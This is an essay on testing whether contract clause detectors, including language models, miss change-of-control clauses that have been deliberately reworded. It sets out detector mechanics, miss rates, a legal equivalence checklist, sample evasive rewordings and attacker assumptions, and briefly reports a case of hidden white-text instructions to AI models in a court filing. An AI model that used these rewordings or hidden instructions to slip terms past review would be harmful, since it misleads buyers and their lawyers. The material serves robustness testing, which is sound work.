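# Adversarial wording in contract review: testing whether clause detectors find terms that have been rephrased to escape them

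## How software finds clauses in contracts, and how often it misses ordinary ones

Contract review is the work of reading a contract to find out what each party may and must do. Much of the work is searching for particular types of clause, and companies and law firms now leave some of the searching to software. A clause detector is any model that reports whether, and where, a contract contains a given type of clause. A disguised clause is one that somebody has deliberately reworded so that a detector misses it, without changing its legal effect. To judge how much harm such rewording can do, a reader first needs to know how detectors work and how often they fail when nobody is trying to fool them.

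The purchase of a company is the usual example. The company may have signed thousands of contracts with customers, suppliers and licensors, and the seller puts them in an online archive called the data room for the buyer's lawyers to examine. Among other things, the lawyers look for change-of-control clauses, which give a party a right, or impose a duty, when the ownership or control of the other party changes. The best-known kind lets a counterparty terminate the contract when the company is sold.

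Suppose the company earns a fifth of its revenue from products made under one licence, and the licensor can end the licence if the company is sold. A buyer who knows this can ask for the licensor's consent before paying, lower its offer or abandon the deal. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions the last two as responses to serious problems found in review. If the buyer's software misses the clause, the buyer pays the full price and learns about the clause from the licensor afterwards.

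The licensor gains most when the software misses the clause. After the sale, it can threaten to end the license and charge the new owner to continue it. The licensor also had the most reason to propose the wording, perhaps years earlier, when the company's own software screened the draft. The seller gains too, because the sale price does not fall.

The alternative, reading everything by hand, is expensive. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wrote in *CUAD* that lawyers at large American firms charge about $500 to $900 an hour. They added that in many transactions, companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars just to verify that the contracts contain no problematic obligations.

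### Three kinds of clause detector

Software first cuts the contract into sentences or clauses. A sentence classifier then scores each piece on whether it is, for example, a change-of-control clause, and the software reports every piece that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers train the classifier on many clauses labelled by lawyers, adjusting its weights until its scores match the labels. *LegalBench*, a collection of 162 legal tests by Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), includes several classification tasks of this kind built from real contracts. The method takes little computation, but the classifier receives each piece alone, without any definition from twenty pages earlier that the clause may depend on.

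An extractor returns a passage instead of a label. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled theirs on reading-comprehension tests. The model takes a short question describing the clause type, followed by a stretch of contract, and outputs the positions where the answer starts and ends. Contracts are usually too long for such a model to process at once, so the software slides a window along the text. Neighbouring windows overlap so that a clause cut off at the edge of one may appear whole in the next.

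Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, documents the remaining steps for one such extractor, whose windows hold up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Inside each window the model gives every token one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end. It also scores the empty answer, which means "nothing here". The software combines promising starts and ends into candidate passages and gives each candidate the score

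*start + end − empty*,

where *start* and *end* are the scores of its first and last tokens and *empty* is the lowest empty-answer score in any window of that contract. Candidates above the threshold go to the lawyer. The 102 contracts in Tekin's test, with 41 questions each, produced 140,359 windows, or about 34 for every question.

Nearly all of these windows contain no relevant clause. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this was true of more than 99% of the windows in their training data, and that a model trained on them in the normal way tends to learn to return the empty answer every time. An extractor can easily learn to do this because the empty answer is correct for most of any contract. Hendrycks and colleagues corrected for the problem by giving the empty windows less weight.

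The third kind of detector is a general language model that a user instructs in plain words. In the simplest setup, the prompt contains the whole contract, a question, and an instruction to quote the relevant sentences or say that there is no such clause. The model does not have to be trained on labelled clauses, and the user can change the definition of a clause by editing a sentence in the prompt. The model can also use definitions and cross-references elsewhere in the contract.

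Many systems instead split the contract first. Klem et al. (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, cut long contracts into chunks for a fairly small model of seven billion parameters, and then choose among the candidate answers that the chunks yield. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Room to Report*, describe LEXI, a system that they are developing with a German law firm for company purchases. It works as follows:

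1. A language model sorts each document in the data room into one of 72 types, and a lawyer can correct the result.
2. The document type determines which questions the system puts to the model.
3. The system divides long documents into overlapping chunks of several pages and runs the questions on each chunk separately.
4. A further call to the model reconciles the answers from the different chunks into one, which may be "not_found".
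5. The software looks for each quoted passage in the document, and highlights it for the lawyer only if it is really there.

The last step guards against invented clauses but not missed ones, because an answer of "not_found" comes with no passage to check. The second step can also cause misses unrelated to the clause itself. If a document is assigned the wrong type and nobody corrects it, the model may never be asked about change of control.

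Other systems select passages before querying the language model. A separate model turns each passage, and a description of the wanted clause, into lists of numbers, and the software selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the description's. Only these passages go to the language model, so even a very capable one cannot find a clause that the retrieval step missed. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) includes a test of this step for 45 clause types. One of its queries is a plain definition of a clause that permits termination when the counterparty's ownership or control changes.

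### Recall, precision and the threshold

Suppose a set of contracts contains 50 change-of-control clauses. A detector reports 80 passages, of which 40 are real clauses. Its recall, the share of real clauses that it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its precision, the share of reported passages that are real clauses, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The ten clauses it doesn't report are misses, or false negatives.

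The threshold is the score above which the detector reports a passage, and the user can adjust it. With a lower threshold, the same detector might report 225 passages, 45 of them real, which raises recall to 90% and lowers precision to 20%. The lawyers find five more clauses but have to read 180 irrelevant passages instead of 40. Recall means little on its own, because a detector that reported every sentence of every contract would reach 100%.

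### The CUAD benchmark and the extractors of 2021

Most published figures on clause detectors come from the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a collection of 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts marked 13,101 clauses of 41 types, including change of control. Hendrycks and colleagues built it with The Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts, using contracts filed publicly with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general, but they also contain many clauses that are rare elsewhere.

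Law students labelled the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training, following more than 100 pages of rules, and three additional annotators verified each label. The question attached to the change-of-control label covers a right to terminate and a requirement of consent or notice, triggered by events such as a merger, a stock sale or a transfer of substantially all assets. The marked text for any one clause type makes up on average only about 0.25% of a contract.

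To decide whether a detector has found a clause, the CUAD scoring rule compares two sets of words: the set *A* in the passage that the experts marked and the set *B* in the passage that the detector returned. After removing punctuation and capital letters, one computes

*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*,

the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The clause counts as found if the result is at least 0.5. Say the experts marked a clause with 40 different words. A returned passage that contains 30 of these and 10 others scores 30/50, or 0.6, and counts. A passage made up only of the 15 words that describe the merger scores 15/40, about 0.38, and the clause goes down as missed. A lawyer who saw those 15 words would probably have turned to the page and read the rest.

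So a miss under this rule can mean that the detector returned nothing, only a fragment, or far too much text. These are very different failures for the buyer. The rule also ignores word order and meaning, so it is a reasonable test of whether the software located the clause, but not of whether it understood it.

The best of the ten models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained in 2021, DeBERTa-xlarge, had a precision of 44.0% at 80% recall. At 90% recall its precision fell to 17.8%, and the other nine models scored zero. The amount of labelled data mattered about as much as the choice of model. Cutting the training data to a tenth lowered a mid-sized model's summary score across all thresholds from 42.6% to 27.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that 80% recall might already be reasonable for some lawyers. It may be enough for a first pass, but the buyer in the example would miss one relevant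 clause in five.

These figures are old, but models of that generation are still available, and Tekin has measured one closely. It is a public version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that its publisher trained on CUAD. For each clause type, Tekin looked for the highest threshold that recovered 90% of the marked passages in 62 training contracts. For 12 of the 41 types, no threshold recovered that many, so Tekin used the lowest one available.

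On the 102 test contracts, the extractor recovered 2,172 of 2,643 marked passages, or 82.2%. It also returned 24,272 passages that matched no marked passage, for a precision of 8.2%. This measure counts a recovered clause once even if several overlapping passages match it. When each returned passage is counted separately, 20.3% matched a marked passage. The extractor should have returned nothing for 2,938 questions, but it gave an answer to 45.4% of them.

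The result was worse for change-of-control clauses. The test set had 26 contracts with such a clause and 76 without. The extractor found 72.6% of the relevant passages (recall), but only 2.5% of the passages it returned were relevant (precision). It returned at least one passage for 75 of the 76 contracts that had no such clause. A buyer could not use this output to decide which contracts to read, since almost all of them would be flagged.

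The software did far better on the neighbouring clause type, which restricts assignment of the contract to a third party, with 84.7% recall and false reports on 20.0% of the contracts without it. An average over 41 types can therefore be a poor guide to the one a buyer cares about. Length also seems to matter. Recall across all types was 74.1% where the longest marked passage had more than 57 words, and 88.0% where it had six or fewer. Tekin treats this only as an association, but drafters control the length of their clauses.

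I would not read much into the exact figure of 72.6%, which rests on 26 contracts.

The thresholds came from a small sample, and no lawyer reviewed the errors. Tekin could not find out which contracts the publisher had used for training, so the model may have been trained on some of the test contracts. The study covers one older extractor under one policy for setting thresholds, and current language models behave differently.

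### Miss rates of language models

Liu and colleagues tested 19 language models from mid-2025 on the same 102 test contracts. Four of the models were commercial, and 15 were open models that a firm can run on its own machines. Each prompt contained the full contract, a question, and an instruction to answer "no related clause" if the model found nothing. They then counted how often each model gave that answer when the experts had marked a clause. The worst model's rate was 30.6%. Only about 30% of the questions had a marked clause, so the rate must be a share of those questions, not of all questions.

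Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported that the clause was absent in 1.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.5% and GPT-4.1 in 7.1%. The open models ranged from 0.0% for Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, to 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B. Gemma's 0.0% is not evidence that it finds clauses well, because a model that nearly always quotes something will rarely report that a clause is absent. Gemma's F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was 0.188, compared with 0.644 for GPT-4.1 mini, the best model in the test.

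The F1 scores cannot be compared directly with the 2021 results, because Liu and colleagues counted a clause as found only if the answer covered the whole marked passage. Settings also made a large difference. The rate at which Qwen3 8B wrongly said a clause was absent fell from 24.8% to 11.0% when it reasoned before answering.

The differences among open models matter in practice because law firms have a duty of confidentiality and often hesitate to send a client's contracts to an outside company. Some will prefer to run a model on their own machines, but small models of that kind had the highest miss rates in this test. A trained detector may serve these firms better. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested models on a related task, deciding whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. An older model trained for that task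 was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the best of ten open language models without such training.

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) reports the most recent miss rates on CUAD itself. The study ran four models on all 510 contracts three times, asking about all 41 clause types in a single prompt. Its two error rates count only mistakes about whether a clause is present or absent.

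| Model | Present clauses called absent | Absent clauses called present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, as if each model had a different threshold for reporting a clause. Llama 3.3 70B missed the most clauses but had the highest overall accuracy, 89.0%, because about two-thirds of the questions have no clause to find, and a model that rarely reports one gets those right. A buyer who chose by accuracy would have picked the model most likely to miss a clause. On clauses about amounts, such as liability caps, Llama missed 52.8%.

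If the average miss rates held for change-of-control clauses, Gemini 3 Flash would miss 45 of 1,000 such clauses in a data room, and Llama would miss 180. It is unclear whether they hold, since Yadav and Gurugubelli give no separate miss rate for this type. They do report that when the models correctly detected a change-of-control clause, the text they extracted differed in substance from the experts' version 68.3% of the time, on average across the four models. This figure calls for caution because the standard was strict (one dropped exception was enough to fail) and the judge was another language model whose verdicts no lawyer had checked. An incomplete extract is also less serious for the buyer than a missed clause, because a lawyer who receives one can still open the contract.

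Two other tests cover newer models, but neither gives a miss rate for CUAD. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26 kinds of information in 24 public contracts, but did not include change of control. Recall was 90.2% for GPT-5.4, 86.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the apparent misses may be correct answers in a different format, because the scoring made no allowance for dates or amounts written in another style. The best F1 score on assignment clauses, the category closest to change of control, was 0.958. Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, a vendor whose own model was tested and ranked first overall.

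The other test is in *Thomson*, a report by Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) on a language model from the publisher Thomson Reuters. The report includes CUAD, recast as questions about single clauses, but gives only a combined score for six contract tests. Kimi K3 led with 77.2, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 74.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 74.4. Chen and colleagues also point out that once a test's questions and answers are on the public web, they can enter the training data of later models. CUAD has been public since 2021, so any current model may do better on its contracts than on a confidential one from a data room.

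### Ordinary misses and chosen wording

All of these studies tested detectors on clauses as their drafters had written them. The wording in CUAD varies a great deal, but the drafters had no evident reason to evade software, and the miss rates are averages over the phrases they happened to use. But a drafter who wants a clause to escape detection, and who has access to the detector or a similar one, can try several versions and keep one that it misses.

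If a detector misses 10% of ordinary clauses and a drafter writes 20 versions of one clause, all with the same legal effect, the chance that at least one escapes would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming each version has an independent 10% chance of escaping. Real versions of the same clause resemble one another, so a detector that catches the first will often catch the rest, and the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher, because a drafter who can see the detector's scores can keep changing the phrases that keep the score high. We therefore can't infer from a 10% miss rate on ordinary wording whether a patient drafter would defeat the detector almost every time or hardly ever.

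## Defining the target clause by its legal effect

The target clause has to be defined by its legal effect, meaning which events trigger it and what the parties may or must do afterwards. The tester can't identify it by its usual wording, because the test removes that wording. Suppose a tester rephrases a change-of-control clause and the detector doesn't flag the new text. The detector has missed a clause if the text still lets the licensor end the licence when somebody buys the company. But if the rewording accidentally removed that right, the detector is correct.

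Lawyers who review contracts without software already look for a clause's legal effect. Litera's *What is Change of Control and How Does it Operate* (2015), a software vendor's guide for junior lawyers, warns that change of control has no standard definition, so they have to read every agreement. In a recent Delaware case, Zevra Therapeutics had pledged its licence agreements to lenders as security. One licence gave the other party, Commave, a right to negotiate first and to match any offer if Zevra decided to transfer its payment rights. The court held that the pledge was such a transfer. Dechert's *Delaware Court Treats Grant of a Security Interest as Triggering Contractual Payment-Assignment* (2026) concludes that checking for an anti-assignment clause (one that forbids a party to hand the contract to somebody else without consent) is not enough. A reviewer should also ask what rights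 the counterparty gains. The pledge did not change who owned Zevra, so this was not a change-of-control clause, but the same method works for one.

A tester should count only effects that come from the contract's own text, because the law creates some effects without any words in the contract. Under an old line of American federal cases, nobody can transfer a patent licence unless the licence expressly allows it. Faegre Drinker's *Will Your Intellectual Property Rights Survive Your Merger* (2003) warns that certain mergers can therefore void a licence that does not mention mergers or transfers, which leaves a detector no clause to find.

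### Trigger and consequence

A change-of-control clause has a trigger, which is the event that sets it off, and a consequence, which is the right or duty that follows. In *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, Haque and Singh (2024) made nearly the same division, into antecedent and consequent, when they had a language model extract rights and duties from CUAD clauses. They classed a right to terminate as a "power" because using it changes what the two sides owe each other.

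The most common trigger is a transfer of shares, usually of more than 50%, though Litera notes that the percentage can be lower or higher. Other triggers are a merger, a sale of all or nearly all of the company's assets, and the replacement of more than half of the board. The law firm Morgan Lewis adds the departure of key executives and a change of suppliers. Neither of these transfers ownership or control, so a tester would do better to treat a clause triggered only by these events as a different type.

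Some drafters end the list of triggers with a catch-all. Morgan Lewis describes an employment agreement that promised the chief executive of Del Global extra pay if anyone used a "technique or device" to change control of the company. A new board took over after a contest for shareholders' votes and dismissed him. The court held that the contest was such a device, although nobody had bought the company, and that Del Global owed him the money.

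Control can also change when a buyer acquires the parent of the company that signed the contract. In *Laredo Ridge Wind v. Nebraska Public Power District*, which Morgan Lewis also recounts, three energy companies needed a utility's consent before they transferred a majority of their "direct ownership interests" outside the Edison group. Edison went bankrupt, NRG Energy bought it, and NRG then sold a parent of the three companies to another corporation. The utility tried to terminate. The court gave "direct ownership interests" its ordinary meaning of ownership of the three companies themselves, and held that the sale of a parent had not required consent.

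Adding the word "indirectly" does not always solve this. According to the law firm Weil's review of such cases, *Pondering One of Diligence’s Seemingly Imponderable Questions*, most courts apply a transfer restriction to companies higher in the group only if it expressly mentions them. In one New Hampshire case, a right of first refusal over a hospital covered indirect transfers and transfers of stock. It still did not apply when somebody bought the owner's corporate great-grandparent, because only the owner and its immediate parent were parties to the agreement. So a clause that restricts a party's actions can fail where a clause triggered by an event, whoever causes it, would probably succeed.

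The consequences vary just as much. Potomac Law ranks a duty to notify the counterparty as the mildest, followed by a need for consent that the counterparty may not unreasonably withhold. It ranks a right to terminate at the counterparty's sole discretion, which amounts to a veto over the sale, as the most dangerous. Some clauses also make payments due early or require the company to buy something back.

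Mintz's *Contract Traps* adds three rights from large customers' standard forms: to put the supplier's source code in escrow, to lock prices for several years, and to extend the contract. A buyer of the supplier may dislike a forced extension at an old price as much as a termination, and a clause can grant that extension without using the word "terminate".

### How the form of the purchase changes the answer

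Whether a clause takes effect depends on how the buyer acquires the company. In a share purchase, the buyer buys the company's shares from its shareholders. The company remains the same legal entity and keeps its contracts, so it assigns nothing, but control of it changes, as Mondaq's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That a Reverse Triangular Merger Is Not an* explains. In an asset purchase, the buyer acquires the contracts, and the company has to assign each one.

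In a reverse triangular merger, the buyer sets up a new subsidiary, which merges into the target company. The subsidiary disappears, the target survives with its contracts, and the buyer owns the target. In a forward triangular merger, the target merges into the subsidiary and disappears.

In *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* (Parsons, 2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether a reverse triangular merger assigns the target's contracts. The target, BioVeris, held patents on a diagnostic technology. A 2003 agreement barred the parties from assigning their rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without the others' written consent. A right passes by operation of law when the law itself transfers it, as when one company's property goes to another in a merger.

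In 2007 Roche bought BioVeris for about $600 million in a reverse triangular merger. Within months it had shut the research and development plant and told every employee when their job would end. Two Meso companies, which were parties to the agreement, sued. They argued that Roche had wanted only the patents and that the merger had the same effect as an assignment.

Parsons ruled against them on this claim. Under Delaware's merger statute, the property of a company that disappears passes to the company that survives, but BioVeris was the survivor, so it kept the rights it already held and assigned nothing. Delaware also does not treat a share purchase as an assignment, and he thought this merger should be treated the same way because both kinds of deal change who owns the company. Most legal commentary agreed, so the parties were unlikely to have expected anything else. He wrote that Meso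 "could have negotiated for a 'change of control provision'" and had not done so.

A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991). National Law Review's *Delaware and California Courts Split as to Whether a Reverse Triangular Merger* (2013) gives the facts. In 1986 Oracle licensed software to D&N Systems, which could not transfer its rights without Oracle's written consent. In 1990 D&N merged with SybaseSub, survived the merger and changed its name to SQL Solutions. D&N argued that only its owner and its name had changed. The court held that a transfer had still occurred, because California courts had found one when the legal form of a business's ownership changed. It also held that federal copyright law required Oracle's consent (Gibson Dunn, 2011).

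Few courts have followed *SQL Solutions*. *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* (Kennedy, Gingold and colleagues, 2013) identifies only one that had cited it with approval, a federal court in New Jersey in 2012. Parsons declined to adopt it. A second federal judge in northern California also declined, in *Florey v. Kleiner Perkins* (2013), writing that the earlier court had not analysed non-assignment clauses at all. According to *Courts Consider Anti-Assignment Clauses And Reverse Triangular Mergers* (2013), the judge noted that no California state court had resolved the question and did not want to guess how one would. Weil's review lists a 2018 California appeal decision that takes Delaware's position. A buyer would still be unwise to ignore *SQL Solutions* where the contract is a software licence under California law.

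The same bar on assignment "by operation of law" may require the counterparty's consent to a reverse triangular merger under one governing law but not under another, so a tester has to fix the governing law before anyone labels clauses. It also makes sense to leave out wordings on which courts disagree, because a detector's answer on them is neither clearly right nor wrong.

### Variation in honest drafting

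Even drafters who aren't trying to hide anything word these clauses in very different ways. Four common forms have the following results when someone buys the company without first asking the counterparty.

| Wording | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Reverse triangular merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on assignment "by operation of law or otherwise" | Normally no consent needed | Consent needed | No consent needed in Delaware; needed under *SQL Solutions* |
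| Bar on assignment, with a change in majority ownership deemed an assignment | Consent needed | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Right to terminate if the company stops being a subsidiary of a named owner | Counterparty may terminate | The contract's assignment rules decide | Counterparty may terminate |
| Definition of the event in one place, right to terminate in another | Counterparty may terminate, if the definition includes share transfers | Counterparty may terminate, if the definition includes asset sales | Counterparty may terminate, if the definition includes mergers or share transfers |

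The bar on assignment "by operation of law" can prevent contract rights from passing to the new company in a merger that the contracting company does not survive. Weil's *Mergers and Restrictions on Assignments by “Operation of Law”* describes a company that sold a mining property and was to receive a further payment if the mine stayed in operation. The company later combined with others into a new entity and ceased to exist. A Delaware court held that the clause covered this combination, so neither the new entity nor anyone else could collect the payment.

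Deemed assignments are common in leases. According to Shaffer (2017), in *Case Law Regarding Impact of Lease Assignment Language on Business Restructurings*, landlords at first prohibited tenants only from assigning the lease, sometimes including transfers by operation of law, but later routinely covered changes in the tenant's majority ownership or control as well. The result is a change-of-control clause under the heading "Assignment". A reader who relied on headings would group it with ordinary bars on assignment, and a detector might do the same.

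A right tied to a named owner can be written without the usual vocabulary. Suppose a licensor may terminate if the licensee "ceases to be a subsidiary of Northfield Holdings". This wording contains no percentage and does not use the words "change" or "control", but it lets the licensor terminate as soon as Northfield sells the licensee. The licensor cannot terminate under this wording if somebody buys Northfield itself, because the licensee is then still Northfield's subsidiary.

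When the drafter puts the definition on page 3 and the right to terminate on page 40, neither passage looks like a change-of-control clause when read alone. Haque and Singh observed that information relevant to one clause is often spread across a long contract. They also found that some CUAD labels for termination clauses left out relevant passages, so even expert labels are an incomplete guide to what a clause does.

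### A checklist for two lawyers

The checklist below covers the trigger and the consequence in yes-or-no questions. Two lawyers should answer them separately, with the whole contract in front of them and the governing law fixed. Weil's *A Critical Determination* advises lawyers to establish whom a clause restricts before asking whether a deal falls under it, so the tester should first name the party whose ownership is to change. In the questions, that party is "the company" and the other party is "the counterparty". Both lawyers should assume that the parent holds all of the company's shares and that the counterparty has not consented to anything.

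Does the contract give the counterparty a new right, or put a new duty on the company, if:

1. a buyer purchases all the shares in the company?
2. a buyer's subsidiary merges into the company, and the company survives?
3. a buyer purchases all the shares in the company's parent?
4. the company sells nearly all its assets but keeps this contract?
5. new directors replace most of the board, and no shares change hands?

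After any event with the answer yes:

6. May the counterparty end the contract?
7. Does the company need the counterparty's consent?
8. Must the company notify the counterparty?
9. Does a payment fall due, or fall due sooner, or do the price or other terms change?
10. May the counterparty use its right without giving a reason?

When comparing a rewording with its original:

11. Are all percentages, deadlines, notice periods and exceptions the same?
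12. Is the new text free of any right or duty that the original lacks?

A contract contains a change-of-control clause if the answer is yes to at least one of questions 1 to 5 and at least one of questions 6 to 9. A rewording is equivalent to the original if the answers to questions 1 to 10 stay the same and the answers to questions 11 and 12 are both yes.

In Question 4, the contract stays with the company. If it passed to the buyer, every ordinary anti-assignment clause would produce a yes, and the checklist could no longer tell the two types apart. Question 11 includes exceptions because many contracts exempt transfers within a group of companies, and a drafter can easily lose or widen such an exemption while rewording. Question 12 is meant to catch rewordings that are stronger than the original. For example, if a drafter turns "the Licensor may terminate if the shares change hands" into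 a promise by the licensee that the shares will never change hands, the licensor may also be able to claim damages.

In a test on CUAD, a clause that gets a yes only on question 9 needs careful handling. CUAD's labels cover termination, consent and notice, so a detector trained on them may never have learned to report a clause that only changes a price.

If the two lawyers disagree on any answer, the tester should revise the wording or drop it. The tester should also report how often the lawyers agreed before they discussed the clause. Automatic comparisons of meaning can do some of this work, but someone must first decide what counts as the same meaning.

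### One clause in six wordings

The licensor from the earlier example might write its clause like this:

> The Licensor may terminate this Agreement if there is a change of control of the Licensee. A change of control occurs when any person comes to hold, directly or indirectly, more than 50% of the Licensee's voting shares, whether by purchase, merger or otherwise. To terminate, the Licensor must give the Licensee thirty days' written notice within ninety days after the Licensor learns of the change.

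Under this clause, a share purchase or a reverse triangular merger triggers the licensor's right, because the buyer acquires the licensee's shares in both. Meso would have been in a much stronger position with such a clause. In an asset purchase, nobody acquires the licensee's shares, so the licensor has to rely on any assignment terms in the contract.

A drafter can replace most of the words with synonyms:

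> A takeover of the Licensee occurs when anyone comes to hold, itself or through others, over half of the Licensee's shares that carry votes, whether by buying them, by amalgamation or in any other way. The Licensor may end this Agreement after a takeover by giving the Licensee thirty days' notice in writing no later than ninety days after finding out about it.

The definition keeps the word "hold" because "own" might leave out a trustee who holds shares for someone else. "Anyone" is safer than "any party", which could mean only a party to the agreement.

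The next version describes the trigger without the word "control" or any substitute for it:

> If any person who did not previously hold a majority of the Licensee's voting shares begins to do so, directly or indirectly and by any means, the Licensor may terminate this Agreement by giving the Licensee thirty days' written notice within ninety days after the Licensor learns of it.

The drafter can also move the whole effect into a definition. Say the licence was to run until the end of 2035 in any case. A clause near the end provides that "this Agreement remains in force for the Term", and the list of definitions at the front contains this:

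> "Term" means the period from the date of this Agreement until 31 December 2035 or, if earlier, the thirtieth day after the Licensor gives the Licensee written notice under this definition. The Licensor may give that notice within ninety days after learning that any person has come to hold, directly or indirectly, more than 50% of the Licensee's voting shares, whether by purchase, merger or otherwise.

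This version also omits the word "terminate", so it is equivalent only if the rest of the contract treats expiry and termination alike. If the licensee could sell its remaining stock after a termination but not after an expiry, the rewording would take away that right and fail the checklist.

Another drafter might split the effect between two clauses, here 3.4 and 17.2, with many pages between them:

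> 3.4 Schedule 2 lists the Licensee's shareholders. For the purposes of this Agreement, Schedule 2 becomes out of date only when any person comes to hold, directly or indirectly, more than 50% of the Licensee's voting shares, whether by purchase, merger or otherwise.
>
> 17.2 The Licensor may terminate this Agreement by giving the Licensee thirty days' written notice within ninety days after the Licensor learns that Schedule 2 is out of date.

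Clause 3.4 looks like a record-keeping requirement, and clause 17.2 looks like a penalty for neglecting it. Without the word "only", the sale of a single share might put the schedule out of date and let the licensor terminate.

The last version looks closer to the original than any of these:

> If any person becomes the registered holder of more than 50% of the Licensee's voting shares, whether by purchase, merger or otherwise, the Licensor may terminate this Agreement by giving the Licensee thirty days' written notice within ninety days after learning of the change.

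The registered holder is the person whose name appears on the company's list of shareholders. If someone buys the licensee's parent, the parent's name stays on that list and the licensor gets no right to terminate. The utility in *Laredo Ridge* lost its case over a similar gap.

| Question | Original | Synonyms | No "control" | Definition | Two clauses | Registered holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
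| 1. Share purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Reverse triangular merger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Purchase of the parent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| 4. Asset sale, contract kept | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5. New board only | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Right to end the contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7–9. Consent, notice, payment or new terms | No | No | No | No | No | No |
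| 10. No reason needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11. Same figures and exceptions | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12. Nothing added | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A forward triangular merger would be harder to mark, because the licensee disappears and nobody then holds shares in it. The original and the four equivalent rewordings all leave this case open.

The registered-holder version is still a change-of-control clause, so missing it lowers a detector's recall. However, it does not have the same legal effect as the original, because the licensor has given up part of its right in order to evade the detector. The tester should therefore leave it out of the attack success rate, which is the share of clauses found in their original wording that the detector misses after rewording. Otherwise the rate would include evasions that weaken the licensor's protection.

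## Building a set of reworded clauses to test with

A test's miss rate depends on what kind of drafter the tester assumes. So before anyone rewords a clause, the tester has to decide what the drafter knows about the detector, how many attempts the drafter gets, and which edits to allow.

No published experiment appears to have disguised change-of-control clauses and measured how many a detector misses, so there is little earlier work to copy. The closest is a 2022 attack on software that looks for unfair terms in consumer contracts. The rest of the evidence comes from film reviews, news articles and other legal tasks, or from attacks that do not reword a clause.

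### Assumptions about the drafter

A drafter who has the model can calculate how much each word of a clause raises or lowers the score. Such access is realistic for some detectors. Anyone can download the RoBERTa extractor that Tekin measured, and if a law firm runs an open model on its own machines, the licensor can run the same model.

The licensor probably can't get the model behind a commercial product but may be able to buy a subscription. It can then upload draft after draft and see which ones the software highlights. It learns more from each upload if the product also displays a score.

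Some drafters know only that software will read the contract, and have to guess which wordings it detects. A tester can imitate them by writing all the rewordings before running any detector, or by choosing wordings that escape one detector and then testing them on others.

The number of attempts depends on the same facts. During a negotiation the two sides may exchange four or five drafts, and the licensee doesn't tell the licensor what its software found in them. If the licensor has its own copy of the software, it can make as many attempts as it will pay for. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) set limits for attacks on the filters that social media companies use against false news. They allowed 50 attempts per text in most experiments and varied the limit from 10 to 250 in another, since estimates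 put the platforms' own limits at 10 to 100 posts a day. Their program also received the filter's exact score, which an ordinary user would not see. No single limit fits every licensor, so a contract test should report its results at several limits.

The permitted edits should be ones that a drafter would risk in a real contract. The licensor needs a clause that a court will enforce, perhaps ten years later. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, so if a clause escapes the detector by being unclear, the licensor may lose the right it was meant to secure. The wording also has to get past the licensee's lawyer, who may read the draft after the software has checked it and will ask about anything strange.

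Tricks with the file, such as white text or look-alike letters, do not belong in the set because they are not rewordings and a drafter caught using them has no innocent explanation. *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, reports that a Connecticut court took away a litigant's right to file electronically after he hid instructions to AI models in tiny white print. The firm argues that visible wording is the greater danger in contracts, but concedes that nobody has yet measured this in a controlled experiment.

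It is hard to predict how odd a rewording will look to people. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, showed readers sentences from film reviews, many of which four programs had altered to fool a classifier. On a scale from 1 (certainly unaltered) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer), readers gave the originals 2.05 on average and the altered sentences 2.42. An earlier survey they describe used a yes-or-no question and found a much wider gap, with readers suspecting 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals.

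Neither figure applies to contracts, because lawyers are paid to question every word, while people reading a film review forgive clumsy writing. To find out whether lawyers would notice the rewordings, a tester can mix them into ordinary contracts and ask lawyers who do not know the purpose to mark anything they would query in a negotiation.

### Four sources of test wording

Real contracts are an obvious place to look for unusual clauses, because nobody could dismiss those clauses as the tester's inventions. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (Adelson and Nyarko, 2025) collects 1,038,766 contracts that public companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2000 and 2023. A collection this large almost certainly contains change-of-control clauses that use none of the usual vocabulary.

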